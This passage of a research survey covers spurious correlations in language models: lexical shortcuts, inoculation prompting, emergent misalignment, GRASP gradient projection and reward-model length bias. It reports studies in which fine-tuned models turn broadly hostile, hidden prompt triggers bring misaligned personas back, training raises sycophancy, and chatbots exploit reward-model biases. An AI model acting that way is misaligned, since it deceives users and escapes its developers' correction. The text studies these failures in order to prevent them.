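Word overlap also affects how LLMs represent sentences. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* with sets of three sentences: an original, a paraphrase, and a distractor that shares many words with the original but means something else. For "The doctor paid the actor", a paraphrase would be "The actor was paid by the doctor" and a distractor "The actor paid the doctor". A layer of the model passes the test if its vectors for the original and the paraphrase are closer to each other than either is to the vector for the distractor.

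Versions of Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 failed many of these tests at every layer, though less often at later ones. Training them to follow instructions improved the later layers but barely changed the first half of the network. Models trained specifically to compare meanings did almost perfectly when the distractor named a different person or place, but struggled when it changed only an attribute or a relation, such as who did what to whom.

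These failures concern distances between vectors, not the model's answers. Mendelson and Belinkov argued that BERT can represent word overlap without basing its label on it. Similarly, an LLM that answers a question can use information that a simple distance ignores. The failures matter directly when someone uses the vectors, for instance, to search documents by meaning. A search for a doctor who paid an actor may then return a document about an actor who paid a doctor as the top result.

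### Correcting answers about clinical notes

If an LLM relies on a shortcut, one can try to correct its answers without retraining it. In *Trajectory-Guided Steering*, Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B decide from hospital discharge summaries whether patients had each of 16 diseases. They asked every question twice with the same note, giving the patient's gender once as male and once as female. The answer differed in 25.1% of cases overall and in 53.5% for hypertension. Some notes presumably reveal the patient's gender, so one of the two prompts may contradict the note, and that contradiction could itself affect the answer.

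Activation steering is an existing remedy that adds a vector to a model's internal values to push it away from an unwanted behaviour. It usually needs pairs of contrasting examples, and therefore some knowledge of the shortcut. The new method only reads the internal values and then adjusts the scores of the two possible answers. At each layer it computes

margin = score for "yes" − score for "no"

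and compares the margin at an early layer, where a preference first forms, with the margin at the last layer. It then does one of three things:

- If both layers favour the same answer and the margin has grown by more than a set threshold, it pushes the output towards that answer.
- If both favour "yes" but the margin has not grown enough, it pushes towards "no".
- Otherwise, it leaves the output alone.

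The push is proportional to the early margin. It can correct an error even when the last layer already favours the answer being pushed, because the method takes its readings before the model writes anything, and the model sometimes goes on to write a different answer.

The method corrected 17.7% of the model's errors and made 1.3% of its correct answers wrong. Because the model had far more correct answers than errors, this amounts to roughly 400 corrections and 200 new errors in about 17,200 answers, a gain in accuracy of just over one percentage point. On the part of the data that allowed a direct comparison, the method had a net gain of 146 correct answers, compared with 3 and 19 for two activation-steering methods. Asking the model to reason step by step corrected 35.7% of the errors but made 47.5% of the correct answers wrong. Responses without a usable answer counted as wrong, which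 may explain part of this loss.

Across all diseases, the share of answers that changed with the stated gender fell from 25.1% to 21.5%. It fell from 53.5% to 38.0% for hypertension, but rose by more than three percentage points for two other diseases. The corrections were concentrated on the shortcut. The method fixed 19.8% of the errors that occurred with only one gender and 4.9% of those that occurred with both. To check whether the first kind is simply easier to fix, Sakib and colleagues pushed every wrong answer equally hard towards the right one, which fixed 13.7% of the first kind and 14.8% of the second. The method needs no examples of the shortcut, but choosing its settings still requires labelled notes. It also works only when the possible answers are known in advance, and the researchers tested it only on models with seven or eight billion parameters.

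## Fine-tuning large language models on skewed data

The LLMs in the previous section answered without any training on the task, but developers often train them further on model answers, human preferences or a company's own documents. This data can also contain spurious correlations. The "label" in this data is usually a whole written answer, so the spurious feature may be a particular word in the answers, their tone or their political slant.

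### Three training methods on contaminated data

To see how much damage such a correlation does, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, planted correlations in training data for three Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters. They compared three training methods:

- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raises the probability of every word in a good answer.
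- Direct preference optimisation (DPO) takes pairs of answers and raises the probability of the better one relative to the worse one.
- Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) has a similar aim but learns from single answers marked as good or bad.

Each dataset came in two versions, one with the correlation in 10% of the examples and one with it in 90%. Some planted patterns added an irrelevant feature, such as a date, to the good answers. Others narrowed the data, for instance by making every arithmetic answer fall between 1 and 5. The table gives percentage accuracy on a wider range of test questions, averaged over the three models.

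| Task and planted pattern | SFT, 10% | SFT, 90% | DPO, 10% | DPO, 90% | KTO, 10% | KTO, 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, certain words in good answers | 55.1 | 56.7 | 77.5 | 78.1 | 80.2 | 80.7 |
| Arithmetic, all answers from 1 to 5 | 53.8 | 64.3 | 78.7 | 77.9 | 80.0 | 75.1 |
| Questions on a passage, certain words in good answers | 46.6 | 46.9 | 30.5 | 30.7 | 31.1 | 30.6 |
| Questions on a passage, a date in good answers | 39.9 | 42.3 | 31.1 | 30.2 | 30.4 | 31.7 |
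| Questions on a passage, answer never in the first 30% | 43.9 | 32.0 | 30.5 | 30.1 | 30.2 | 29.0 |
| Questions on a passage, good answer always "no answer" | 46.5 | 10.8 | 30.9 | 28.4 | 30.7 | 20.0 |
| Following instructions, three-word vocabulary | 38.5 | 32.9 | 40.1 | 37.1 | 38.4 | 39.9 |

DPO and KTO were more accurate at arithmetic, and SFT was usually more accurate on questions about a passage. But these gaps already existed at 10% contamination, so they are weaker evidence of robustness than the change from 10% to 90%. Over that range, SFT lost 36 points when the good answer was always "no answer", while DPO lost at most three points on any task in the table. In two other instruction tests, most models scored close to zero at both levels.

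DPO may have been stable only because it changed the models less. Shuieh and colleagues ran SFT for three passes through the data and the other two methods for one, and SFT's learning rate was four to seven times as high. DPO's accuracy on the passage questions stayed between 28% and 31% whatever the training data contained, as one would expect if the training had little effect. Scores for the untrained models would help settle this, but the comparison doesn't include them.

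The irrelevant words and dates barely reduced accuracy, because a model that adds a needless date to a correct answer is still correct, whereas a sentiment classifier that relies on "Spielberg" gives wrong labels. Accuracy therefore doesn't reveal this kind of shortcut unless the shortcut replaces the right answer, as "no answer" does.

*Correlation or Causation* (2025) compared how versions of the 7-billion-parameter model Mistral reach their answers. Supervised fine-tuning made the final answer depend more directly on the wording of the instruction. Direct preference optimization reduced that dependence but also weakened the link between the model's written reasoning and its answer. Rewards learned from preference data can also teach a model new spurious features, such as length.

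### Asking for the shortcut during training

Researchers usually handle a skewed dataset by changing the data or the loss. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) instead changed the instructions. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct to score the sentiment of restaurant reviews from 0 to 4. Each prompt contained a review and a list of the topics it mentioned, such as food or service. They selected the training reviews so that those mentioning ambiance always scored 3 or 4 and all others scored 0 to 2. The test reviews reversed this correlation, so a model that relied on ambiance did badly.

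The remedy, called inoculation, was to add a sentence to every training prompt, such as "Reviews with the ambiance category have higher sentiment than other reviews", and leave it out at test time. The best of the six sentences tested recovered most of the accuracy lost to the skewed data. Even the worst clearly beat leaving the training prompts unchanged and stating at test time that any score was possible regardless of category. Sentences that named food or shoe size instead of ambiance worked much less well, so the gain doesn't come merely from using different prompts for training and testing. Inoculation also helped when the correlation involved food and the prompts listed no topics, which made the link harder for the model to detect.

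Small differences in wording affected the result. Stating that ambiance reviews have higher scores worked better than telling the model to give them higher scores, and listing the topics worked better than referring vaguely to reviews "about ambiance". The labels in this experiment are all correct, and the statement is true of the training set. It gives the model a reason for the pattern that applies only while the statement is in the prompt.

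Like the bias-only model in a product of experts, the sentence already accounts for the shortcut, so the model gains little by learning it. Wichers and colleagues express their version of the idea as a formula. Let T be the strength of the unwanted behaviour, here how much higher the model scores a review just because it mentions ambiance. If training brings T to the level that the data reward, then

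T after training, normal prompt = T before training, normal prompt + k × (T rewarded by the data − T before training, with the added sentence)

The factor k is the share of the change that carries over from the training prompts to normal ones. In an invented example, the untrained model scores ambiance reviews 0.1 points too high, training on the data rewards a gap of 1.0, and k is 0.8.

| Added sentence | Gap before training, with the sentence | Gap after training, normal prompt |
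|---|---|---|
| About shoe size | 0.1 | 0.82 |
| Vague, about ambiance | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Precise, about ambiance | 0.9 | 0.18 |
| Exaggerated, about ambiance | 1.3 | −0.14 |

The more strongly a sentence makes the model use the shortcut before fine-tuning, the less of the shortcut is left for the model to learn. If the sentence does this too strongly, fine-tuning pushes the model away from the shortcut.

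This suggests choosing a sentence by measuring its effect on the untrained model, which requires no fine-tuning. For the reviews, Wichers and colleagues compared the untrained model's performance on data with the training correlation and on data with the reversed one. The difference between the two scores showed how strongly a sentence elicited the shortcut. This difference had a correlation of 0.90 with accuracy after inoculated training. That figure covers six ambiance sentences and a few neutral or irrelevant ones, so it may mostly reflect the gap between relevant and irrelevant sentences. In three other experiments, on cheating in programming tasks, agreeing with users' wrong answers and writing toxic replies, the correlation was between 0.57 and 0.69.

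The formula also predicts when inoculation will do harm. In a small test with GPT-4.1 mini, the researchers trained the model on responses that were both playful and brief, and asked for brevity in the training prompts. The resulting model was playful but not brief, as intended. When the responses were empathetic and playful, asking for playfulness also prevented the model from learning empathy, because playful responses tend to be empathetic. An instruction that elicits a wanted behaviour along with the unwanted one inoculates against both. This would be a problem for features like negation in NLI, where it is hard to write an instruction that separates the spurious and genuine uses of a word.

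### Shortcuts that return on cue

Wichers and colleagues acknowledge that someone has to know about a correlation before they can describe it in a prompt. The instruction can also be sensitive to wording. In their experiments on users' wrong answers, changing "Behave as if the above solution is correct" to "Respond as if" made it much less effective. Preliminary experiments on programming and toxic replies suggest that the protection may weaken with longer training, perhaps because the model comes to interpret the instruction differently.

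A more serious objection is that the model may still have learned the shortcut, but made its use depend on the prompt. When Wichers and colleagues put the ambiance sentence back at test time, the inoculated model relied on ambiance more than a model trained without the sentence did.

Most of the evidence on this problem comes from research on emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues discovered in 2025. They fine-tuned models on a narrow kind of harmful output, such as insecure code, and the models then gave harmful or hostile answers to unrelated questions. In a paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) largely prevented this by training with the system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) "You are a malicious, evil assistant". But the bad behaviour partly returned when they tested the model with "You write secure code".

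Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found more such triggers. In one experiment, they trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, mixed with 3,000 ordinary examples. Without inoculation, the model gave its name as Hitler in 31% of its answers to questions formatted like those 90. Training with the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" reduced this rate to almost zero in most runs, but repeating the prompt at test time raised it to nearly 100%. Testing with "When roleplaying, be funny!" gave rates from 0% to 90%, depending on the run, and even "Never adopt any unexpected characters" often brought the persona back. A different inoculation prompt left fewer triggers, so it is hard to predict how many will remain.

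Two changes to the training data reduced the problem. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give false answers to trivia questions. When given the exact inoculation prompt, the model gave misaligned answers to other questions 21.6% of the time if another model had written the training answers, and 11.6% of the time if GPT-4.1 had written them itself. In the second case, prompts with a harmless or opposite meaning no longer had any effect. Including written reasoning in the training answers also reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

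Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, tested whether a model's internal state predicts which prompts will bring a behaviour back. They inoculated Qwen models against several kinds of harmful advice. The 7-billion-parameter models gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time with an empty system prompt and 48.1% of the time with the inoculation prompt, which openly asks for malice. For many other prompts, the researchers compared the model's internal vector just before answering with its average vector on the inoculated training examples. The rank correlation between this similarity and the rate of misaligned answers was 0.89, against 0.67 for the similarity between the texts of the prompts. For the 14-billion-parameter models, the figures were 0.77 and 0.51. Similar internal states would explain how a prompt about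 secure code can trigger misaligned answers, but a correlation doesn't establish that the similarity causes them.

Several groups have tried to tighten the boundary. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) uses the inoculation prompt only for flawed training examples and varied ordinary prompts for clean ones. In all its experiments with harmful advice, this led to less emergent misalignment than inoculating every example. However, this requires knowing which examples are flawed, and the restaurant data has no exceptions to set apart because every review fits the correlation.

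In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) first trained a model on documents about a special mode, marked by an invented token, in which AI systems may behave badly. They then fine-tuned it on risky advice with that token in the prompt, and tested it without the token. In one version, 21% of its answers to similar questions were risky, compared with 49% for a model that had the same fine-tuning but had not been trained on the documents. Ordinary inoculation prompting reduced risky answers further. Prompts resembling the training prompts still brought misalignment back without the token.

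Only one of these experiments on returning behaviour used the restaurant reviews, the test in which Wichers and colleagues put the ambiance sentence back. The behaviour is probably less likely to return in a review classifier that always runs with the same prompt than in a chatbot whose users can write anything.

### Training a model to agree with itself

Consistency training teaches a model to give similar answers across repeated samples or different versions of a prompt, usually with the model's own outputs as the training signal. It doesn't require a description of the correlation. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) tested it on models fine-tuned on restaurant reviews with the same link between ambiance and high scores.

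Five of the methods generate new training answers, for instance by sampling three answers and keeping the one with the highest probability under the model. On average, each of the five changed the failure rate on the reviews by less than four points. About half of the 173 runs improved, as would be expected by chance.

Two other methods use pairs of prompts, one with a misleading cue and one without. Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) teaches the model to give the same answer with the cue as it gave without it. It reduced the failure rate by 13.2 points on average and helped in 14 of 20 runs. Activation consistency training (ACT), which trains the model to have matching internal values on the two prompts, increased the failure rate by 9.5 points and helped in 6 of 20 runs. For neither method is the split between runs that it helped and runs that it didn't statistically significant.

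A model may consistently score reviews by their mention of ambiance, in which case its consistency doesn't reveal the error. Africa and Mani found that training for consistency clearly tended to increase sycophancy, the tendency to confirm a user's wrong answer. Only 25% of 174 runs reduced it. They suggest that models agree with the user however a question is worded, so training for consistency reinforces the habit. Their models were already sycophantic, so the models' own answers contained the fault that the method was supposed to remove.

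### Emergent misalignment as a spurious correlation

Researchers could write an inoculation prompt for emergent misalignment only after Betley and colleagues discovered it. In *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026) look for a method that doesn't require knowing about the problem in advance. They begin by treating emergent misalignment as a spurious correlation.

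On their account, whoever builds a dataset decides both what task it teaches and how the examples come about. The insecure code came from a language model that had instructions to hide subtle vulnerabilities, as a malicious programmer would. Every example therefore combines the task of writing insecure code with a malicious persona, and nothing in the data separates the two. If one thinks of a model as choosing between personas, then

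P(response | prompt) = the sum over all personas of P(response | prompt, persona) × P(persona | prompt)

Fine-tuning on the insecure code raises the probability of the malicious persona for all prompts, including those unrelated to programming, which the training data did not contain. If this probability rises from 0.1% to 5%, and the persona gives a harmful answer 80% of the time, the share of harmful answers rises from 0.08% to 4%.

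As evidence, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues cite an experiment in which Betley and colleagues kept the insecure code but had users request it for teaching purposes. The models did not become broadly misaligned. However, Dubiński and colleagues later found that their GPT-4.1 models trained on this data gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the test prompts also mentioned preparing materials for a class, compared with 0.3% for GPT-4o. The teaching context seems to have become a trigger for misalignment, at least in GPT-4.1.

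Mixing in ordinary data can have the same result. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish and contained poison. The model gave no misaligned answers to general questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a user said they were bored on a fishing trip. The harmless recipes were counterexamples to a general malicious persona, but they did not remove the link between fish and harmful answers.

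How easily emergent misalignment appears and disappears may depend on artefacts. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, alternated harmful and harmless training data and found that the results depended heavily on superficial features of the datasets. The apparently rapid recovery after harmless training largely disappeared once they controlled for response length.

### Projecting the shortcut out of the gradient

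The method of Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, GRASP (gradient projection of associated spurious patterns), looks for the spurious correlation in the weights of a model that has already learned it. A weight matrix in a network turns an input vector into an output vector. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap form of fine-tuning, keeps the original matrix W and learns a change ΔW with a simple structure. A singular value decomposition splits ΔW into a sum of components,

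ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + ...

Each component measures how far the input points in the direction v and adds a proportional amount of u to the output. The singular values σ give the components' strengths, starting with the strongest. GRASP has three stages:

1. Fine-tune the model with LoRA in the ordinary way.
2. For each adapted matrix, save the vectors u and v of the strongest component, then discard the fine-tuned model.
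3. Fine-tune the original model again. At every step, replace the gradient g for each matrix with g − (uᵀgv) × uvᵀ.

For a 2 × 2 matrix, suppose that u and v both point along the first axis and the gradient is

| 3 | 1 |
|---|---|
| 2 | 4 |

Then uᵀgv is 3, and the projection changes only that entry, to 0. The model can still learn to use the input direction v for other outputs, or to produce u from other inputs, but it can't strengthen the link from v to u. The common optimiser AdamW rescales gradients, which could restore some of the link, but it restored little in practice. In the medical experiment, the average share of the weight change along the blocked component fell from 0.718 to 0.015.

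GRASP resembles the penalty on parameter changes that Chew and colleagues used to stop "spielberg" from drifting towards words of praise. Their penalty discouraged every change to the network, whereas GRASP blocks only one component per matrix.

### When the strongest component is the shortcut

The strongest component could just as well be the task. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues prove that it approximates the spurious factor under three assumptions:

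- The spurious factor is coherent, meaning that it pushes the weights in the same direction in every example and only the strength of the push varies.
- The task is complex, so that its part of the gradient is spread fairly evenly over many directions.
- The correlation surprises the pretrained model, so that the spurious push is much stronger than the average push from the task and than random variation between examples.

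Let A be the average strength of the spurious push, B the strength of the average task push, and r the number of directions over which the task is spread. With enough training examples, the match between the strongest component and the spurious factor, where 1 is perfect, is at least

1 − 2B / (A × √r)

If the spurious push is five times as strong as the task's push and the task covers 16 directions, the match is at least 0.9. If the two pushes are equally strong and the task covers only four directions, the lower bound on the match is zero, which guarantees nothing.

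The first assumption fails if a dataset contains several unrelated shortcuts, or one shortcut that takes a different form in each example. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues extend the proof to factors with several components. One would identify these components by a sharp drop in the singular values after the last one. In their experiments, they removed only one component per matrix.

The second assumption fails for narrow tasks. Sorting reviews into positive and negative may be one, since most of what the model has to learn could lie along a single direction from criticism to praise. GRASP might then remove what the model needs to learn. The researchers chose datasets on varied subjects to avoid this, and did not test GRASP on the kind of classification tasks used in most research on shortcuts.

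The third assumption fails when the model has already learned the correlation in pretraining. A model pretrained on many enthusiastic reviews of Spielberg's films may already associate his name with praise, and the same could hold for a social stereotype. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues regard this as an advantage, because the theorem then does not imply that the algorithm has found a spurious factor. But the algorithm still returns a strongest component and removes it, whatever it represents. They recommend inspecting the components before removing them, which requires some of the human judgement that the method was meant to avoid.

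In the experiments described below, the strongest component accounted for an average of 60% of the variance in the weight change in the medical case and 63% in the financial case. This supports the idea of one dominant factor but doesn't show what that factor is. The effect of blocking it is better evidence.

### Blocking a link or deleting a concept

An older method, concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), by Casademunt and colleagues (2025), deletes the unwanted concept. Researchers first find a direction d in the model's internal vectors that represents the concept, for instance with principal component analysis (PCA) or a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks the vectors down into more interpretable features. During fine-tuning, CAFT replaces every vector h at the chosen layers with h − (h · d) × d, so the model has to learn the task without that concept. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues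 object that the task may need the concept. For example, a representation of malicious intent is useful to a model that writes or recognises insecure code. Similarly, BERT's accuracy on MNLI collapsed when LEACE erased word overlap from its vectors.

They compared the methods on three datasets. They trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on insecure code, and a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on either bad medical advice or 3,407 Reddit posts about personal finance, 70% of them right-leaning. In the table, misalignment is the percentage of misaligned answers to general questions, excluding incoherent ones. Political lean is the average rating of texts on topics such as immigration, from 0 (left) to 1 (right). The task score is the percentage of completions with vulnerabilities for the code dataset, and a rating from 0 to 5 for the other two.

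| Dataset | Training | Unwanted effect | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | Ordinary | 4.0% misaligned | 93.9% |
| | CAFT with PCA | 0.5% | 84.8% |
| | CAFT with a sparse autoencoder | 2.4% | 87.3% |
| | GRASP | 0.0% | 92.3% |
| Bad medical advice | Ordinary | 2.7% misaligned | 2.28 |
| | CAFT with GRASP's direction | 1.3% | 2.85 |
| | Ordinary, direction deleted at test time | 0.3% | 1.18 |
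| | GRASP | 0.5% | 2.28 |
| Slanted financial advice | None | lean of 0.336 | 1.69 |
| | Ordinary | 0.473 | 0.77 |
| | CAFT with GRASP's direction | 0.459 | 0.87 |
| | Ordinary, direction deleted at test time | 0.416 | 0.82 |
| | GRASP | 0.397 | 0.99 |

On insecure code, GRASP removed all measured misalignment and kept almost all of the task performance, so the strongest component can't have been the task. It also did better than the same projection with a direction found from labelled examples, which allowed 0.6% misalignment after one pass through the data and 3.3% after two. The lead over CAFT is less certain. 0.5% of the test's 800 answers is about four, and GRASP needed three passes to reach 92.3%. After two passes it scored 86.2%, between the two CAFT results.

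Counting incoherent answers raised the ordinary model's misalignment rate from 4.0% to 59.1%, so most of the answers included in the higher figure were incoherent. GRASP's rate was 0.0% either way. However, the test questions contained no cues from the training data, and Dubiński and colleagues found that models can pass such tests and still misbehave when a prompt resembles their training data. Nobody has reported testing GRASP with prompts of that kind.

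The medical task score measures how well the model gives the subtly bad advice it was trained on. The researchers wanted to confine this behaviour to medical questions, not to remove it. GRASP kept the trained behaviour at the same level as ordinary training while cutting broad misalignment to about a fifth. CAFT kept more of the trained behaviour but removed only about half of the misalignment. Deleting the direction at test time reduced misalignment the most, but the model then refused 65 of the 800 general questions, compared with 10 for GRASP, and often failed to engage with medical ones.

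The financial data is the most realistic of the three because people wrote the posts, although the researchers selected them to lean right. Ordinary fine-tuning moved the model 0.137 to the right on unrelated topics, and GRASP reduced this shift to 0.061. But the original model leaned less to the right than any of the fine-tuned ones and gave more substantial financial advice, scoring 1.69 against 0.99 for GRASP. The best way to avoid the spurious correlation would have been not to fine-tune on these posts.

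All of these experiments used LoRA, and the result may depend on that choice. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes work by Drake and Eberstadt in which fine-tuning with LoRA on insecure code activated a misaligned persona already present in a 32-billion-parameter model, but training all the weights on the same data did not. The strongest component of a LoRA update may therefore be a poor guide to what a model learns when developers train all of its weights.

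## Removing length bias from reward models

Developers often train a reward model on preference data to score a chatbot's responses, then train the chatbot to get high scores. A spurious correlation can do more harm here than in classification, because the chatbot writes the texts itself and can produce more of whatever the reward model overvalues, most famously length.

### From pairs of responses to a score

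A reward model is usually a pretrained language model with an extra output layer that turns a prompt and a response into a single score r. The training data consist of prompts with two responses each, one of which somebody preferred. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons, turns the two scores into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

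The loss is again the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the actual choice. If the preferred response scores 2 and the other scores 1, that probability is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. As in classification, the model can lower the loss by giving higher scores to responses with any feature that is more common in preferred responses, even if that feature isn't why they were preferred.

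People tend to prefer longer responses. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, cite an estimate by Findeis and colleagues that a rule favouring length reproduces 57.1% of the human choices in Chatbot Arena, a large public collection of votes on chatbot responses. A reward model that knew only the lengths would minimise its loss by scoring the longer response ln(0.571/0.429) = 0.286 higher. That is a small difference, but the next stage magnifies it. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains the chatbot to raise its average reward, minus β times a measure of how far it has moved from the starting model. The ideal result is

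new probability of a response ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

With β = 0.1, a reward difference of 0.286 multiplies the odds of the longer response by about 17. If the two responses were equally likely before, the chatbot now gives the longer one about 95% of the time.

Unlike a director's name, length can be relevant, because a more detailed answer can be more useful. Lamparth and colleagues cite evidence that reward rises with length when the extra words add information. Length therefore has both a genuine and a spurious link with the label, as negation does in NLI.

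Formatting and agreement with the user cause similar problems. On RM-Bench, a test that varies the style of the responses being compared, the top-ranked reward model chose correctly in 89.0% of pairs when style favoured the better response and in 46.6% when it favoured the worse one. Sharma and colleagues found that matching the user's beliefs was among the best predictors of which response people preferred.

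These biases persist in recent reward models. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, four of them close to the best available. For each of a set of school mathematics problems, they compared an incorrect answer with two correct ones, a short one averaging 171 words and a wordy one averaging 477. An older model based on DeBERTa favoured wordy answers. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the data to remove length bias, were biased against length and sometimes preferred a concise wrong answer to a wordy correct one.

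All five reward models also preferred direct wrong answers to hedged wrong ones. Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the correct answer reduced their accuracy by 22.6% on average. When a user suggested a wrong answer to a question the models could otherwise get right, they preferred the user's answer in 24% to 63% of cases.

### Subtracting, separating and rewriting

The simplest remedy subtracts a length term from the reward:

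corrected reward = reward − λ × (number of tokens / 100)

Suppose one response has 200 tokens and a reward of 10, and another has 150 tokens and a reward of 9. With λ = 4, the corrected rewards are 2 and 3, so the shorter response now scores higher. Zeyu Huang and colleagues (2025) use a more flexible version that fits a curve of reward against length on a sample of responses and subtracts the curve.

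A second approach separates length from quality inside the reward model. ODIN, a 2024 method, trains two output layers, one to correlate with length and the other not to, and keeps only the second for training the chatbot. Fein and colleagues' method needs no retraining. They average the model's final vectors separately for long correct answers and for short ones, then scale the difference between the averages to a unit vector p. They remove the direction p from every final vector with the same projection that CAFT uses during fine-tuning.

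For example, suppose a short answer has the vector (1, 2) and a wordy version of it has (3, 2), so p is (1, 0). An output layer with weights 0.5 and 1 scores them 2.5 and 3.5. After the projection, both vectors are (0, 2) and both scores are 2. As with LEACE, the projection also removes any information about quality that lies along p.

The third family of methods changes the training pairs. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) introduces Crome, a method developed at Google DeepMind and elsewhere. A language model first lists the qualities that matter for a question, such as factual accuracy, then rewrites an answer to make one of them better or worse. The original and the rewrite form a new training pair with a known preference, much like the edited film reviews of Kaushik and colleagues.

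A rewrite may change length as well, since a clearer explanation is often longer. To counter this, Crome also pairs the same two answers with an unrelated question and labels them a tie. Neither answer is any use there, so the reward model should learn to ignore whatever differences remain. If Δ is the difference between the two scores and σ(Δ) = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ)), the loss for a tie is

−½ × (log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ))

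This is lowest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal, and rises to 1.13 when they differ by 2. (The printed loss has an extra minus sign here, which would reward large differences.) Nobody has to name the spurious features, but the language model has to identify the genuine ones correctly.

The table gives accuracy in per cent on RewardBench, a benchmark of response pairs. All three reward models started from Gemma-2-9B and compare two responses directly. RRM is an earlier method that also adds artificial pairs.

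| Training | Average | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 81.2 | 97.9 | 63.6 | 77.5 | 85.9 |
| RRM | 82.5 | 97.1 | 71.1 | 74.7 | 87.3 |
| Crome | 87.8 | 97.5 | 72.3 | 87.1 | 94.4 |

With the Bradley-Terry formula instead, Crome's lead over RRM shrank from 5.3 points to 2.0, and it did worse on hard chat. Srivastava and colleagues also tested best-of-N selection, where a chatbot writes N responses and the reward model picks one. With 32 responses per prompt, GPT-4 preferred Crome's choice in 45.5% of cases and RRM's in 22.0%, and judged the rest ties.

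### A length penalty and its side effects

Lamparth and colleagues describe what they call reward bias substitution, arguing that removing one bias can push a chatbot towards another. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, one of the reward models from the study by Fein and colleagues. The training algorithm, GRPO, sampled four responses to each prompt and made those with above-average rewards more likely. The researchers subtracted the length term given above, with λ set to 0, 4 or 8, and trained four models for each value.

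They then tested the models on 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU and 1,000 open factual questions from TriviaQA. For the open questions, each model also stated the probability that its answer was correct. The table shows the averages, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Measure | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response length (tokens) | 192 | 204 (194–212) | 188 (181–195) | 170 (161–179) |
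| Multiple-choice accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 (0.59–0.62) | 0.61 (0.59–0.63) | 0.62 (0.60–0.63) |
| Accuracy on open questions | 0.56 | 0.56 (0.53–0.58) | 0.52 (0.47–0.57) | 0.41 (0.29–0.52) |
| Stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 (0.78–0.82) | 0.82 (0.80–0.83) | 0.84 (0.82–0.85) |
| Confidence separates right from wrong (0.5 = chance) | 0.71 | 0.72 (0.71–0.74) | 0.71 (0.67–0.74) | 0.65 (0.62–0.69) |
| Correct answers abandoned when the user objects | 0.65 | 0.58 (0.52–0.64) | 0.65 (0.59–0.70) | 0.60 (0.54–0.66) |

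The penalty shortened responses as intended, but at λ = 8 the models got far fewer open questions right and were slightly more confident. A developer who checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have missed both changes. Training without the penalty produced neither, so RLHF alone doesn't explain them.

Average confidence exceeded accuracy by 24 points at λ = 0 and by 43 points at λ = 8. The models can fairly be called overconfident, but 15 of the 19 additional points come from lower accuracy and only 4 from higher confidence.

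The strongest penalty, λ = 8, also overcorrected for length. Unpenalised training had lengthened responses by only 12 tokens, perhaps partly because responses were limited to 256 tokens, but λ = 8 cut them to 22 tokens below their original length. At λ = 4, which roughly restored that length, the changes in accuracy and confidence were within the range of chance, though four runs per setting may be too few to detect a small effect. The clear harm came from the penalty that overcorrected, and the experiment covered one chatbot, one reward model and one set of prompts.

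### How the pressure moves to another feature

A reward model can favour both length and confidence, and the two are linked in the chatbot's writing. Lamparth and colleagues cite evidence that language models hedge and elaborate more when they are uncertain. Removing the hedges therefore shortens a response but also makes it sound more confident, which the reward model favours.

As a simple example, suppose the starting chatbot's responses vary in length and confidence according to a normal distribution, with both features measured in standard deviations and a correlation of ρ between them. The reward is 0.4 per unit of length plus 0.3 per unit of confidence, and β is 1. According to the formula for the ideal result of RLHF, training then changes average confidence by 0.3 + 0.4ρ and average length by 0.4 + 0.3ρ. Without the length term in the reward, training changes average confidence by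 0.3 and average length by 0.3ρ.

| Correlation ρ in the starting chatbot | Length, full reward | Length, corrected reward | Confidence, full reward | Confidence, corrected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | +0.25 | −0.15 | +0.10 | +0.30 |
| 0 | +0.40 | 0 | +0.30 | +0.30 |
| +0.5 | +0.55 | +0.15 | +0.50 | +0.30 |

In the first row, the reward for length held confidence down because longer responses were less confident. When the correction removes that reward, confidence rises three times as much, although the reward for confidence hasn't changed. If a penalty overshoots and makes the weight on length −0.4, confidence rises by 0.50. This would fit the experiment, where confidence barely moved without the penalty and rose most under the strongest penalty.

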